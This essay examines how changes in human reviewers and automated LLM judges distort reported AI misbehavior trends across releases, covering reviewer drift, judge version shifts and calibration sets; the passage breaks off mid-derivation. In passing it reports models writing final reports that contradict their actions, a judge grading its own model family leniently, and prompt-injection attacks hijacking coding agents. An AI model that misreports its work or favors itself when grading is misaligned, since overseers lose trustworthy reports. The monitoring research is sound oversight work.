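凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them", describes the experience of a worker it calls Katya. She had been on a Mercor project for two days when it suddenly paused, and a few days later a manager announced its cancellation. Mercor soon offered her another job, apparently rating chatbot conversations on qualities such as tone and how well the chatbots followed instructions. The training call was 45 minutes after the offer, on a Sunday evening. She took the job and worked until she had to sleep. One worker's account doesn't show how common this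 is, but Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

A developer that moves review work from employees to a vendor between releases can change who the reviewers are, how experienced they are and how feedback is handled. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed two groups of professional annotators for about a year. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, while 16 of the 24 external ones had less than three. The internal group could ask questions and get immediate, personal replies. The external group's feedback went in batches to an intermediary, who decided how to pass it on.

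### Does experience make people more consistent?

Little public evidence seems to exist on how people who review AI misbehavior change over time, partly because records are poor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that datasets of human preferences don't reliably identify the raters and usually omit what they had seen before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks. An outside analyst who has only dates and labels can't tell whether the labeling changed because reviewers were replaced or because the same reviewers began to judge differently.

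Education researchers have better data, and their results conflict. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) studied people who rated teaching quality in school lessons. The raters' severity drifted a lot during their first days and kept drifting for nearly two years. Even with experience, they never converged on a common standard.

Early drift is especially risky when a new team labels one model version before the next, because whatever the reviewers learn in between will look like a difference between the models.

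Scoring drifted much less in a large school testing program. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge compared scoring across the years 2016 to 2018, using student answers that experts had already scored. According to Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary by the company that employed the researchers, scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly more severe for short answers in English. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

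Training and monitoring probably explain much of the contrast. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), another study from the company, describes the procedure for a 2017 English test. The 1,329 raters studied a rubric and sample answers for every score, practiced with feedback, and had to score at least seven of ten test answers correctly. Once they started work, 5% of the answers they received were hidden benchmarks with expert scores, and a second person independently scored 15% of answers. Supervisors used the results to decide whose work to check more closely. Raters can also lose the job if their work slips, according to an official of the Smarter Balanced testing consortium quoted in Education Week (2015).

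The 2022 study found no meaningful change in the raters' average accuracy over time, although individuals varied considerably from day to day. But it covered a single season, and scores came an average of only 16 days after the rater started on that question. The task was also easier to standardize than classroom observation. Raters scored short written answers 0, 1 or 2 and could compare them with examples of each score. Judging whether an agent misled a user seems closer to judging a lesson, at least when the rubric covers intent.

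The reassuring result for students doesn't apply to misbehavior rates. Students' scores combine many questions, so drift toward severity on one can offset drift toward leniency on another, whereas a flag rate is based on a single count of rare events. One point in 432 is about 0.2%. The two scales aren't really comparable, but if reviewers began flagging an extra 0.2% of acceptable outputs, a flag rate of 1% would rise by about a fifth.

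Reviewer strictness matters more for misbehavior trends than it often does in testing, because the flag rate rises whenever reviewers become stricter. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, a 2011 thesis by Park, tracked raters month by month on a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, and used simulations to see how drift would affect the classification of test takers. Changes in strictness did little harm to classification, while changes in how well raters told good answers from bad ones did more.

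Long-term agreement with experts can also look better than it is. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed practitioners who had learned to rate children's mental health on a standard scale. The average correlation between their total scores and the correct scores was 0.990 at first, 0.989 after a year and 0.986 after three. This is good evidence that people can keep ranking cases consistently, but the correlation wouldn't have changed if every rater had become one point more severe on every case. The three-year figure also covers only 193 of the original 315 people, and the other 122 may have been less accurate.

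### Tired reviewers and shared habits

Fatigue can change a person's labels within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked at CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each classified 200 small images in order. Their average accuracy was 94.9%. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. Another improved at the start, stayed close to perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose these two workers because their accuracy drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is.

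The first worker answered only 6 of 10 attention checks correctly. The second got 8 and passed, even though their accuracy had changed during the session. Attention checks evidently detect people who stop trying more reliably than they detect people whose judgment slips a little.

In the 2017 English test, evening raters were slightly less accurate than daytime raters. Their scores were 0.012 points further from the experts' scores, compared with an average error of 0.16. The evening shift lasted 3.75 hours and the daytime shift 6.5, so long hours on the task are not the obvious cause. Perhaps some evening raters had already worked a full day elsewhere. An effect this small would matter to a trend only if one model version's outputs went mostly to evening raters, which could happen in a rush before a release.

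Individual lapses tend to average out over a large pool of reviewers, but changes that many reviewers share do not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, because the raters face the same material, workload and supervision. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data of their own yet. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes from safety labeling and content moderation, which are closer to misbehavior review than ordinary preference ranking is.

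Colleagues can also influence one another until their team has its own standard. There was little sign of this in the English test, where raters worked in 98 teams and differences between teams accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. It may be more likely when reviewers settle hard cases in a chat channel without expert benchmarks to correct them.

### When misbehavior becomes rare

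As a model improves, its reviewers see less misbehavior, and this may change how they judge. The low-prevalence effect described earlier makes people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction across seven studies.

In the first experiment, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the spectrum fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began calling some purple dots blue. The same thing happened when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who did best. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue.

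The last study most closely resembles reviewing misbehavior. Participants played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals, ranging from very ethical to very unethical. Once unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Feedback seems to determine which effect occurs, at least for simple judgments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with 51 people in the main analysis and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more dots blue after the cut. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. In both cases, people changed how blue a dot had to be before they called it blue, while their ability to tell the colors apart barely changed.

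The researchers think that people without feedback notice themselves saying yes less often and try to correct for it, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious.

To see what this could do to a trend, suppose misbehavior falls by half, from 2% of outputs to 1%. On the old version, reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 0.5%, which gives a flag rate of 2.09%. The error rates for the new version are invented:

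| Reviewers on the new version | Sensitivity | False-flag rate | Flag rate | Change in flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as before | 80% | 0.5% | 1.30% | −38% |
| Widen the concept (no feedback) | 85% | 1.3% | 2.14% | +2% |
| Become more cautious (feedback) | 65% | 0.3% | 0.95% | −55% |

When a later model misbehaves less, reviewers who widen their idea of misbehavior can hide the whole improvement, while cautious reviewers exaggerate it. If a later model got worse, reviewers without feedback might become more tolerant and hide that too, so their trend line would be too flat whether models improved or got worse.

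Reviewers of AI outputs probably find out only occasionally whether they were right, because reference labels are expensive. They therefore seem more likely to widen what they count as misbehavior than to narrow it. But if a company began correcting its reviewers' false alarms between two releases, they could narrow it instead, and the company could report an improvement that came from its feedback rather than from the model.

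The laboratory results may not fully apply to reviewing AI misbehavior. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just finished a round with feedback didn't widen the category once the feedback stopped. Lyu and colleagues also cite work in which fingerprint examiners became more cautious with feedback but showed neither effect without it. Half of the items in these experiments were targets at the start, whereas misbehavior is usually rare to begin with. The experiments are a closer match when people check only the outputs a monitor has flagged as suspicious, since a large share of those may be real misbehavior.

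Lyu and colleagues suggest slipping cases with known answers into experts' work and giving feedback on those, though they note that the effects of such partial feedback are unknown.

### Human labels that aren't entirely human

Some people hired to rate AI outputs have been using AI to do it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Contractors on one such project rate ChatGPT's responses and check them for excessive sycophancy, among other things. All three said the rules forbid using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One contractor claimed to see it "all the time". The accounts are anonymous and don't show what share of labels is affected.

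If reviewers paste outputs into a chatbot and copy its verdict, a supposedly human pool becomes partly an automated judge that nobody chose or tested. The pool's error rates could then change whenever the chatbot is updated or the employer cracks down on its use. Reviewers who use the same chatbot would also tend to agree with one another, so agreement could rise while accuracy fell. Accuracy could instead rise if the chatbot judges better than a tired person, but that change would still distort the trend.

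Contractors who use AI to do their work are hard to catch. An internal document quoted by Cox tells the people who check contractors' work not to rely on AI detection tools. These checkers look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Writing style can reveal AI use in a written critique, but not in a bare "flag" or "pass".

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing between outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst. When misbehavior is rare, even a few random labels can greatly inflate the flag rate. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 0.2% flag 0.998% of outputs when 1% are misbehavior. If one label in a hundred is instead decided by a coin flip, the flag rate rises to about 1.49%. If the developer found and removed the reviewers who labeled at random before its next release,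 the flag rate would fall by about a third even if the new model misbehaved just as often.

Random labels are fairly easy to detect because half of them are flags. Reviewers who pass everything are harder to spot because their accuracy stays high. If a tenth of reviewers passed everything, the pool's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 72%.

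## What changes when an automated judge is replaced?

Human review teams usually change a few people at a time, but a developer that relies on one automated judge in effect replaces the whole team whenever it changes the judge. This happens fairly often because providers retire old models and developers want stronger judges that can follow longer, more complicated agent runs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) say that people usually keep the prompt, the score threshold and the rest of the software the same, and treat the new model as an upgrade.

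Even switching to a more accurate judge can distort a trend. Suppose the old judge catches 50% of misbehavior, the new one catches 80%, and both flag 0.2% of acceptable outputs. Misbehavior falls from 1% of outputs in one model release to 0.8% in the next. The old judge flags 0.70% of the first release's outputs and the new judge flags 0.84% of the second's, so the developer reports a 20% rise in misbehavior when it fell by 20%.

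A better judge can also make misbehavior appear to fall when it hasn't, because it may make fewer false flags. If the false-flag rate drops from 0.6% to 0.2% while sensitivity stays at 80% and the misbehavior rate stays at 1%, the flag rate falls by 28%. So a developer can't tell which way the trend is wrong just from knowing that the new judge is better.

### Three judges and their successors

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, using three families of open-weight models whose exact versions they could freeze. Old and new judges used the same prompt to score the same machine learning research proposals, which were adapted from conference submissions. Of these proposals, 48 formed a calibration set (a fixed sample for checking judges), which included 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones. The pool was a larger set, sampled without regard to flaws.

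The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, and the share of the top-scoring 30% of the pool that changed when the judge was replaced.

| Replacement | Calibration set | Pool | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

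The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one but also better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, with the gap between their scores widening from 1.88 to 3.17. The old Qwen had underrated sound proposals, so some of the leniency was a correction. The old Gemma had overrated flawed proposals, and the new Gemma corrected this by scoring more strictly. Whether a new judge is more lenient or stricter seems to depend on the old judge's errors, which a developer can't identify without reference labels.

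Gemma's average shift across the pool was small enough to be due to chance, but its shifts within parts of the pool were large. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest.

Mistral's average is even less informative, because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone spot-checking its explanations could easily have approved it. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its lists separated sound from flawed proposals better than its predecessor's did. The failure depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored some of the spread in scores, and on 48 code-review items the same replacement did not make scores bunch together.

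The 59% figure overstates the effect of the replacement, because running the same judge twice also changes the selection, and the old Mistral was already unstable. Zhang and Yang estimate that changing versions added 14 percentage points of turnover for Mistral beyond what repeated runs produced, compared with 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. The single repeated score is much better evidence than turnover that the new Mistral had failed.

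Zhang and Yang later tested two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the calibration set and by 0.73 on the pool. DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model by 0.42 on the calibration set. The five replacements show that a newer judge is not always harsher, but they are too few to show whether leniency or strictness is more common. The judges were also rating research rather than looking for misbehavior.

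### Shifted scale, changed order, lost resolution

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a replacement can fail. Here a judge scores five outputs from 0 to 10 for how serious the misbehavior is, and the developer flags any score of 6 or more.

| Output | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
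| D | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Number flagged | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With a shifted scale, every score rises by one point and output C crosses the threshold. The developer can recalibrate by subtracting a point from every score or raising the threshold to 7, which restores the original flags.

If the new judge changes the order, B and D trade places. The average score and the number of flags stay the same, so a developer that checked only those would see no problem. Recalibration can't undo the swap, because raising, lowering or stretching the whole scale leaves B above D. The developer has to rescore the old outputs with the new judge, or keep the old judge.

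A judge that has lost resolution gives every output the same score. If that score is 5, the judge flags nothing, and if it were 6, the judge would flag everything. Recalibration can't help because the scores no longer distinguish worse outputs from better ones. Zhang and Yang recommend against deploying such a judge.

Even when both judges flag the same number of outputs from the old version, a changed order can distort the trend once the model's behavior changes. If the next version produces two outputs like B and none like D, the old judge will flag only E, and flags will fall from two to one. The new judge will flag E and both outputs like B, and flags will rise from two to three. Whether the model appears to have improved therefore depends on which judge is used.

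The real judges didn't fit these types exactly. Zhang and Yang describe the change in Qwen mainly as a shifted scale, in Gemma as a changed order and in Mistral as lost resolution. But Qwen's rankings also changed by more than repeated runs could explain, so by their criteria it needs rescoring too. Adjusting Qwen's scores with a formula based on at least 40 proposals from the pool typically removed 76 to 81% of the average shift. But even a formula fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation between proposals in how much the two versions' scores differed. For Gemma, formulas based on 80 proposals usually removed less than two thirds of the average shift.

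Zhang and Yang propose a test to identify which problem a new judge has, using only about 200 calls on a calibration set before the judge scores anything important. They check first for lost resolution, then for a changed order, and then for a shifted scale. The test would have detected Mistral's collapse. However, they settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the two commercial pairs are the only independent trials. For GPT-5.5, the test correctly indicated that recalibration was needed but understated the problem. The two GPT versions placed 12.5% of proposals in the calibration set on opposite sides of the selection threshold, compared with 33% in the pool. Recalibration reduced the pool figure to 19%.

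### Would the same information make the judges agree?

An old judge and a new one may give different scores simply because they know different things. For example, the new judge may know more about recent research and so notice flaws that the old one missed. If so, giving both judges the same information should bring their scores together.

Zhang and Yang gave old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of neutral facts about each of 128 proposals. The gap between old and new shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the analysis ruled out a reduction of 0.14 or more. Irrelevant facts in the same format shrank the gap slightly more, so any small effect of the lists seems to have come from their format.

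They also gave the judges short notes on defects, drawn from flaws human reviewers identified. The notes seemed to help with Qwen but showed no benefit in a planned repeat with Mistral.

These results don't rule out a knowledge gap. A language model had compiled the material, and by a rough word-matching measure, the fact lists mentioned only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had verified, while the defect notes mentioned 29%. A thorough account by an expert might work better. For now, a developer shouldn't assume that two judges will assign the same labels just because they receive the same logs and background documents.

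### Are new judges more accurate?

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had already shown that developers can't assume an improvement. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. In their main tests, they had each judge choose the better of two answers and compared its choices with reference labels.

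Only two of 18 comparisons between one judge and the next showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky examples, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a reliable difference, and their accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

The two studies agree that a newer judge isn't automatically better, and that a changed score may come from the judge rather than the outputs. They differ in what they could detect. Zhang and Yang point out that comparing accuracy would have missed Mistral's collapse. Similar accuracy also offers little reassurance to anyone counting rare misbehavior, because a test with a few hundred examples could easily miss a rise in false flags big enough to distort the trend.

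Yang and colleagues also report that, in their experiment with debates between judges, the software that reads the judges' answers recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and didn't log how often this happened. A misbehavior monitor could have the same problem. If a new judge formats a tenth of its verdicts in a way the software can't read, and the software treats those as passes, flags will fall by about a tenth even if the new judge reaches the same verdicts as the old one.

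### Scoring earlier models again

The usual remedy is to rescore earlier models with the current judge. In the first example, the new judge would flag 1.00% of the old version's outputs and 0.84% of the new version's, so the developer would report a 16% fall instead of a 20% rise. The true fall is 20%. The measured fall is smaller because false flags add the same amount to both rates.

A developer can score an old model version with the new judge by rescoring stored outputs or by having the old model produce new ones. Rescoring stored outputs changes only the judge, but the old version may have faced different tasks from the new one. If the old model is still available, the developer can generate new outputs from both versions on the same tasks.

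Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit, in which one AI model probes the model under test in simulated scenarios and another scores the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports 2,600 sessions for each model it compares. The card for Claude Opus 5 reports about 3,200 per model, and the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 about 4,100. Claude Mythos 5 appears in both of the later cards, and the session counts differ, so Anthropic must have tested it again for the newer one.

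Mythos 5 was also the judge in both of those cards, but their scores still aren't interchangeable. Between the two cards, the list of scenarios grew from about 1,600 to about 2,100, and Anthropic changed one of the models that do the probing. Both cards warn that absolute scores are hard to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are therefore best compared using the scores in the newer card, without the score from Opus 5's own card.

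Anthropic had the same judge grade training episodes from every model since Claude Opus 4.6 for misbehavior. In training environments that the models shared, the judge found that the final report contradicted the model's actions in 0.59% of Opus 4.6's episodes and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports scores for three earlier GPT-5.6 models on the workplace software test and for models as far back as GPT-5.5 on the health tests. OpenAI doesn't always use its latest model as the judge. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for oversight gaming by Astra.

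The Mythos 5.1 card also shows how much an old figure can mislead after a change of instrument, in this case an automated attacker rather than a judge. The security company Gray Swan built a stronger version of the attacker that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack Claude during coding tasks. Anthropic published results from both versions. The old attacker succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.3% against Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards. The new attacker succeeded in 91% and 57%. Anyone who compared Opus 5's old figure with Fable 5.1's new one would see a twentyfold increase, although Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the new attacker. (A safety filter handed many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, which complicates the comparison further.)

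### What a shared judge leaves uncorrected

Using one judge for both versions removes the effect of changing judges, but the judge may still err differently on each version. If the new judge in the first example catches 80% of the old version's misbehavior but only 60% of the new version's, the flag rate falls from 1.00% to 0.68%. The developer then reports a 32% drop in misbehavior when the true drop is 20%.

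The most direct evidence of this problem is Li's finding that judges accepted more of the failed patches from stronger coding agents, since each judge assessed every agent. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, provides related evidence. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4 mini met a statistical standard for replacing a human grader on solutions written by people, but not on solutions written by AI models. The study had few human graders, and two versions of one model probably write more alike than people and AI models do.

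Anthropic's figures for false reports are open to the same doubt. A loss of sensitivity could explain the entire drop from 0.59% to 0.18% only if the judge were 31% as likely to catch a false report from Mythos 5.1 as one from Opus 4.6. That seems unlikely, so Mythos 5.1 probably does misreport its work less. Anthropic built this judge to flag only clear-cut cases, which is a sensible way to avoid false flags when misbehavior is rare. But if newer models' false reports are less blatant, the judge will miss more of them and the figures will exaggerate the improvement.

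A judge may also favor its own family of models. Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. If Anthropic made it the next judge, scores for Claude models could improve from one card to the next without any change in the models. If the leniency were the same for all Claude models, rescoring the older ones with the new judge would remove this effect from comparisons among them, but not from comparisons with another company's models. The existing audit shows no obvious sign of favoritism, since Mythos 5 scored its own overall behavior as worse than that of Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

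A second judge could reveal some of these differences. For the Opus 4.8 audit, Anthropic used two models to probe, and switching between them never turned a significant advantage for one audited model into a significant disadvantage. Scoring the same sessions with two judges would check the judge in a similar way. It would miss errors the judges share, and Yang and colleagues found that panels of different judges gained less from voting than they would have with independent errors.

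Small errors can also accumulate over several releases. Suppose each system card uses one up-to-date judge to compare a new model with its predecessor, and the judge's sensitivity is always a tenth lower on the newer model. If misbehavior stays constant and false flags are rare, each card would report a decline of about 10%. A reader who combined five such comparisons would conclude that misbehavior had fallen by about 41%.

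## What can a fixed calibration set show, and what does it miss?

A developer that uses the same judge model for every version still has to check that the judge hasn't changed, because a provider can update a model without announcing it. Human reviewers can also change how they label over time. The usual check is a calibration set, a fixed collection of outputs with reference labels that reviewers score again at intervals. Because the outputs stay the same, a shift in how reviewers label them must come from the reviewers.

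### Building and using the set

A calibration set needs both misbehavior and acceptable outputs. If the true rate of misbehavior is 1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about ten cases. Past flags are an easier source, but they leave out everything reviewers missed, which makes reviewers' sensitivity look too high. Some cases should therefore come from experts slowly rechecking outputs that reviewers passed.

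Acceptable outputs are easy to find, but the set needs a lot of them. If the false-flag rate triples from 0.2% to 0.6%, reviewers will wrongly flag about six of 1,000 acceptable outputs instead of two, which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues derived a rule for dividing a labeling budget so that the corrected rate is as precise as possible. With misbehavior as the positive result, it is roughly:

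acceptable outputs / cases of misbehavior = (1/q − 1) × √(f / (1 − s))

For reviewers with a sensitivity of 80%, a false-flag rate of 0.2% and a flag rate of about 1%, this gives about ten acceptable outputs for each case of misbehavior. Even with 1,000 acceptable outputs and 100 cases of misbehavior, a corrected rate of 1% would be uncertain by almost 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

Published advice often suggests smaller sets, but it usually concerns average quality scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling a judge's scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple linear correction was the better choice with 100 items, and a more flexible correction was better with 1,500. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on a fixed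 set and matching the mean and spread of its scores to those of the human scores. This can correct a shift in the judge's scale but not a change in how it ranks the items.

Next, the developer has to settle the reference labels, and experts often disagree about them. Jiapeng Li, who also ran the coding-agent study, analyzed web-browsing attempts from AgentRewardBench. Two experts labeled 84 of these attempts and agreed on 89.3%. Leaving out disputed cases makes the set easier than real work. A developer could instead keep disputed cases as a separate group and track how often reviewers flag them. A change in that share would show that the reviewers had changed, even though nobody knows the right labels.

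Human reviewers may take more care over calibration items if they can recognize them. The items should therefore be mixed in with their ordinary work and have the same format, as in the school test where 5% of answers were hidden benchmarks. Automated judges should receive the items through the same software as everything else, so that the check also catches faults such as unreadable verdicts counted as passes.

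One changed label means little. When Jiapeng Li's three judges scored the same patches again later, they repeated their earlier verdicts only 88.5 to 92.4% of the time. The developer should look at error rates over the whole set, and track sensitivity and false flags separately. Suppose a set has 200 cases of misbehavior and 800 acceptable outputs:

| | First scoring | Later scoring |
|---|---|---|
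| Misbehavior missed | 40 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 8 of 800 | 24 of 800 |
| Agreement with reference labels | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Flag rate on real traffic with 1% misbehavior | 1.79% | 3.85% |

Agreement is the same both times, but the flag rate on real traffic more than doubles.

### Memorized items, leaked items and old labels

Reviewers may start to remember items they see repeatedly. A reviewer who remembers passing an output may pass it again, even though they would now flag a similar one they hadn't seen. The calibration set would then miss the drift it is meant to detect. Drawing each round's items at random from a large pool makes this less likely.

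An automated judge doesn't normally remember earlier calls, but its developer may have trained it on the calibration items if they were public. Suppose this training raises a new judge's sensitivity on the set to 95%, while its sensitivity on other outputs remains 80%. A developer that corrected its flag rate using the 95% figure would estimate a misbehavior rate of 0.84% when the true rate was 1%, and could report a 16% improvement that never happened. Keeping the set private helps, as does holding back some comparable items that no reviewer or judge has seen. A large gap between scores on the familiar and unfamiliar items would suggest memorization or a leak.

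Reference labels can also go out of date. Yitao Li points out in *Who Drifted* (2026) that if the standard changes, a judge that correctly follows the new standard will disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted. The remedy is to re-label the items under the current standard and measure a new baseline. When a developer replaces items, it should have the same reviewers score the old and new items together for a while. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the reviewers changed or the set became easier or harder.

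### Did the judge change, or the product?

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li) describes an automatic way to use a calibration set. A company monitors the quality of an AI product with a cheap judge that scores every response and a stronger judge that scores a sample. When the scores fall, the company needs to know whether the product has become worse or the stronger judge has become stricter.

Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside 200 items with human ratings. During monitoring, the strong judge scores one of these items, chosen at random, after every five ordinary responses. The software records the gap between the judge's score and the human rating and compares it with the average gap when monitoring began. This works even if the judge disagrees with people, as long as it keeps disagreeing by the same amount.

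The company wants to check for a change after every item, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. Each check can give a false alarm, so the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of checks. Yitao Li tried a common approach, which repeats a test at the 5% level on a moving window of recent items. Although nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

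His alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each calibration item, bets part of the stake that the gap will be above its original average. After each item, the stake is multiplied by:

1 + λ × (new gap − original average gap)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier items. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often anyone checks. A second series uses bets that the gap will be below average, to catch changes in the other direction. With five rating scales there are ten series, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

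A separate test, also valid at any time, looks for a fall in the product's scores. The software then assigns the blame as follows:

- If neither test raises an alarm, it reports no change.
- If the calibration test raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the product test does, it blames the judge.
- If only the product test has raised an alarm by the end of the waiting period, it blames the product.

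A worse product can't affect the calibration items, so an alarm on them must come from the judge or from chance. A changed judge can set off both alarms, which is why the judge is blamed when both occur. The product may also have become worse, but the company can't trust the product alarm until it has recalibrated the judge.

Yitao Li tested this on ratings of assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and ratings of summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. In some runs he made the judge stricter by changing its prompt, and in others he replaced it with a newer model that was slightly more lenient. The table shows the verdicts in 60 runs of each kind, with a waiting period of 300 items:

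| What really changed | Assistant responses: judge / product / no change | Summaries: judge / product / no change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 / 0 / 58 | 2 / 0 / 58 |
| Product became worse | 2 / 41 / 17 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| Judge became stricter | 57 / 3 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |
| Both of these | 53 / 7 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |
| Newer, more lenient judge | 60 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 10 |

These results are good, but the last row was an easy case. The product test detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have triggered it. The rows with a stricter judge are the real test of whether the method attributes a change to the right cause.

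The software also needs enough calibration items. With 50 items instead of 200, scored a quarter as often, it detected the lenient judge in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Another test used an artificial shift toward strictness and a shorter waiting period. With the smaller set, the software wrongly attributed the judge's change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses and 58 of 60 on summaries, because the product alarm went off long before the calibration alarm. Even with the full set, the software typically took about 500 items after the change to detect the lenient judge.

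The test can also miss a change that doesn't move the average. When the judges rated assistant responses for correctness, the newer judge's average differed from the old one's by only 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the two gave the same score to just 70% of responses. For misbehavior, a developer could test the bad items and the acceptable ones separately, so that a rise in sensitivity couldn't hide a change in false flags. Changes confined to one topic would still be hard to detect, because each test pools all topics.

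The experiments used ratings of general quality, and the changes were sudden. A false-flag rate that rises gradually from 0.2% to 0.6% would be much harder to detect, since most acceptable items would get the same label before and after the rise.

### The blind spot

The method can distinguish a changed judge from a worse product because changes to the product don't affect the calibration items. For the same reason, a fixed set can't show whether an unchanged judge makes more mistakes on a new model's outputs.

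The judge described earlier catches 81% of lies when most are blatant but 54% when most are subtle. If the lies in the calibration set are mostly blatant and the next model's are mostly subtle, the judge will still catch 81% of the lies in the set, and *Who Drifted*'s software will correctly report that the judge hasn't changed, even though it catches only 54% of the next model's lies.

A fixed calibration set can show a judge's stability but, as Jiapeng Li writes, "not its validity on the outputs being compared". In his coding study, GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on which agent wrote them. A set built from any one agent's patches would have given a steady rate that was badly wrong for many of the other agents. When he later added eight agents, he had the judges rescore 100 of the original patches, but only to check that the judges were consistent.

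Fixed sets are still useful because they can rule out a changed reviewer as the cause of a trend. Zhang and Yang's test shows that they can also reveal a broken replacement judge before it scores anything important. But finding that a judge is stable addresses only one of the two ways reviewer error can distort a comparison.

### Correcting one version with another's error rates

A calibration set also provides estimates of s and f, which a developer can use to correct its flag rates. Since q = f + J·p, the true rate is:

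p = (q − f) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Subtracting f removes the flags that reviewers would raise even if the model never misbehaved, and dividing by J makes up for the misbehavior they miss.

The correction is exact if s and f are right for the outputs in question. With transported calibration, the developer measures them on the old version's outputs and applies them to the new version too, which saves the cost of labeling the new version's outputs. To see what can go wrong, write the new version's flag rate in terms of the old error rates:

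q_new = f_old + J_old·p_new + D

D is the bias from differential error in the earlier decomposition. Subtracting f_old and dividing by J_old gives:

corrected rate = p_new + D / J_old

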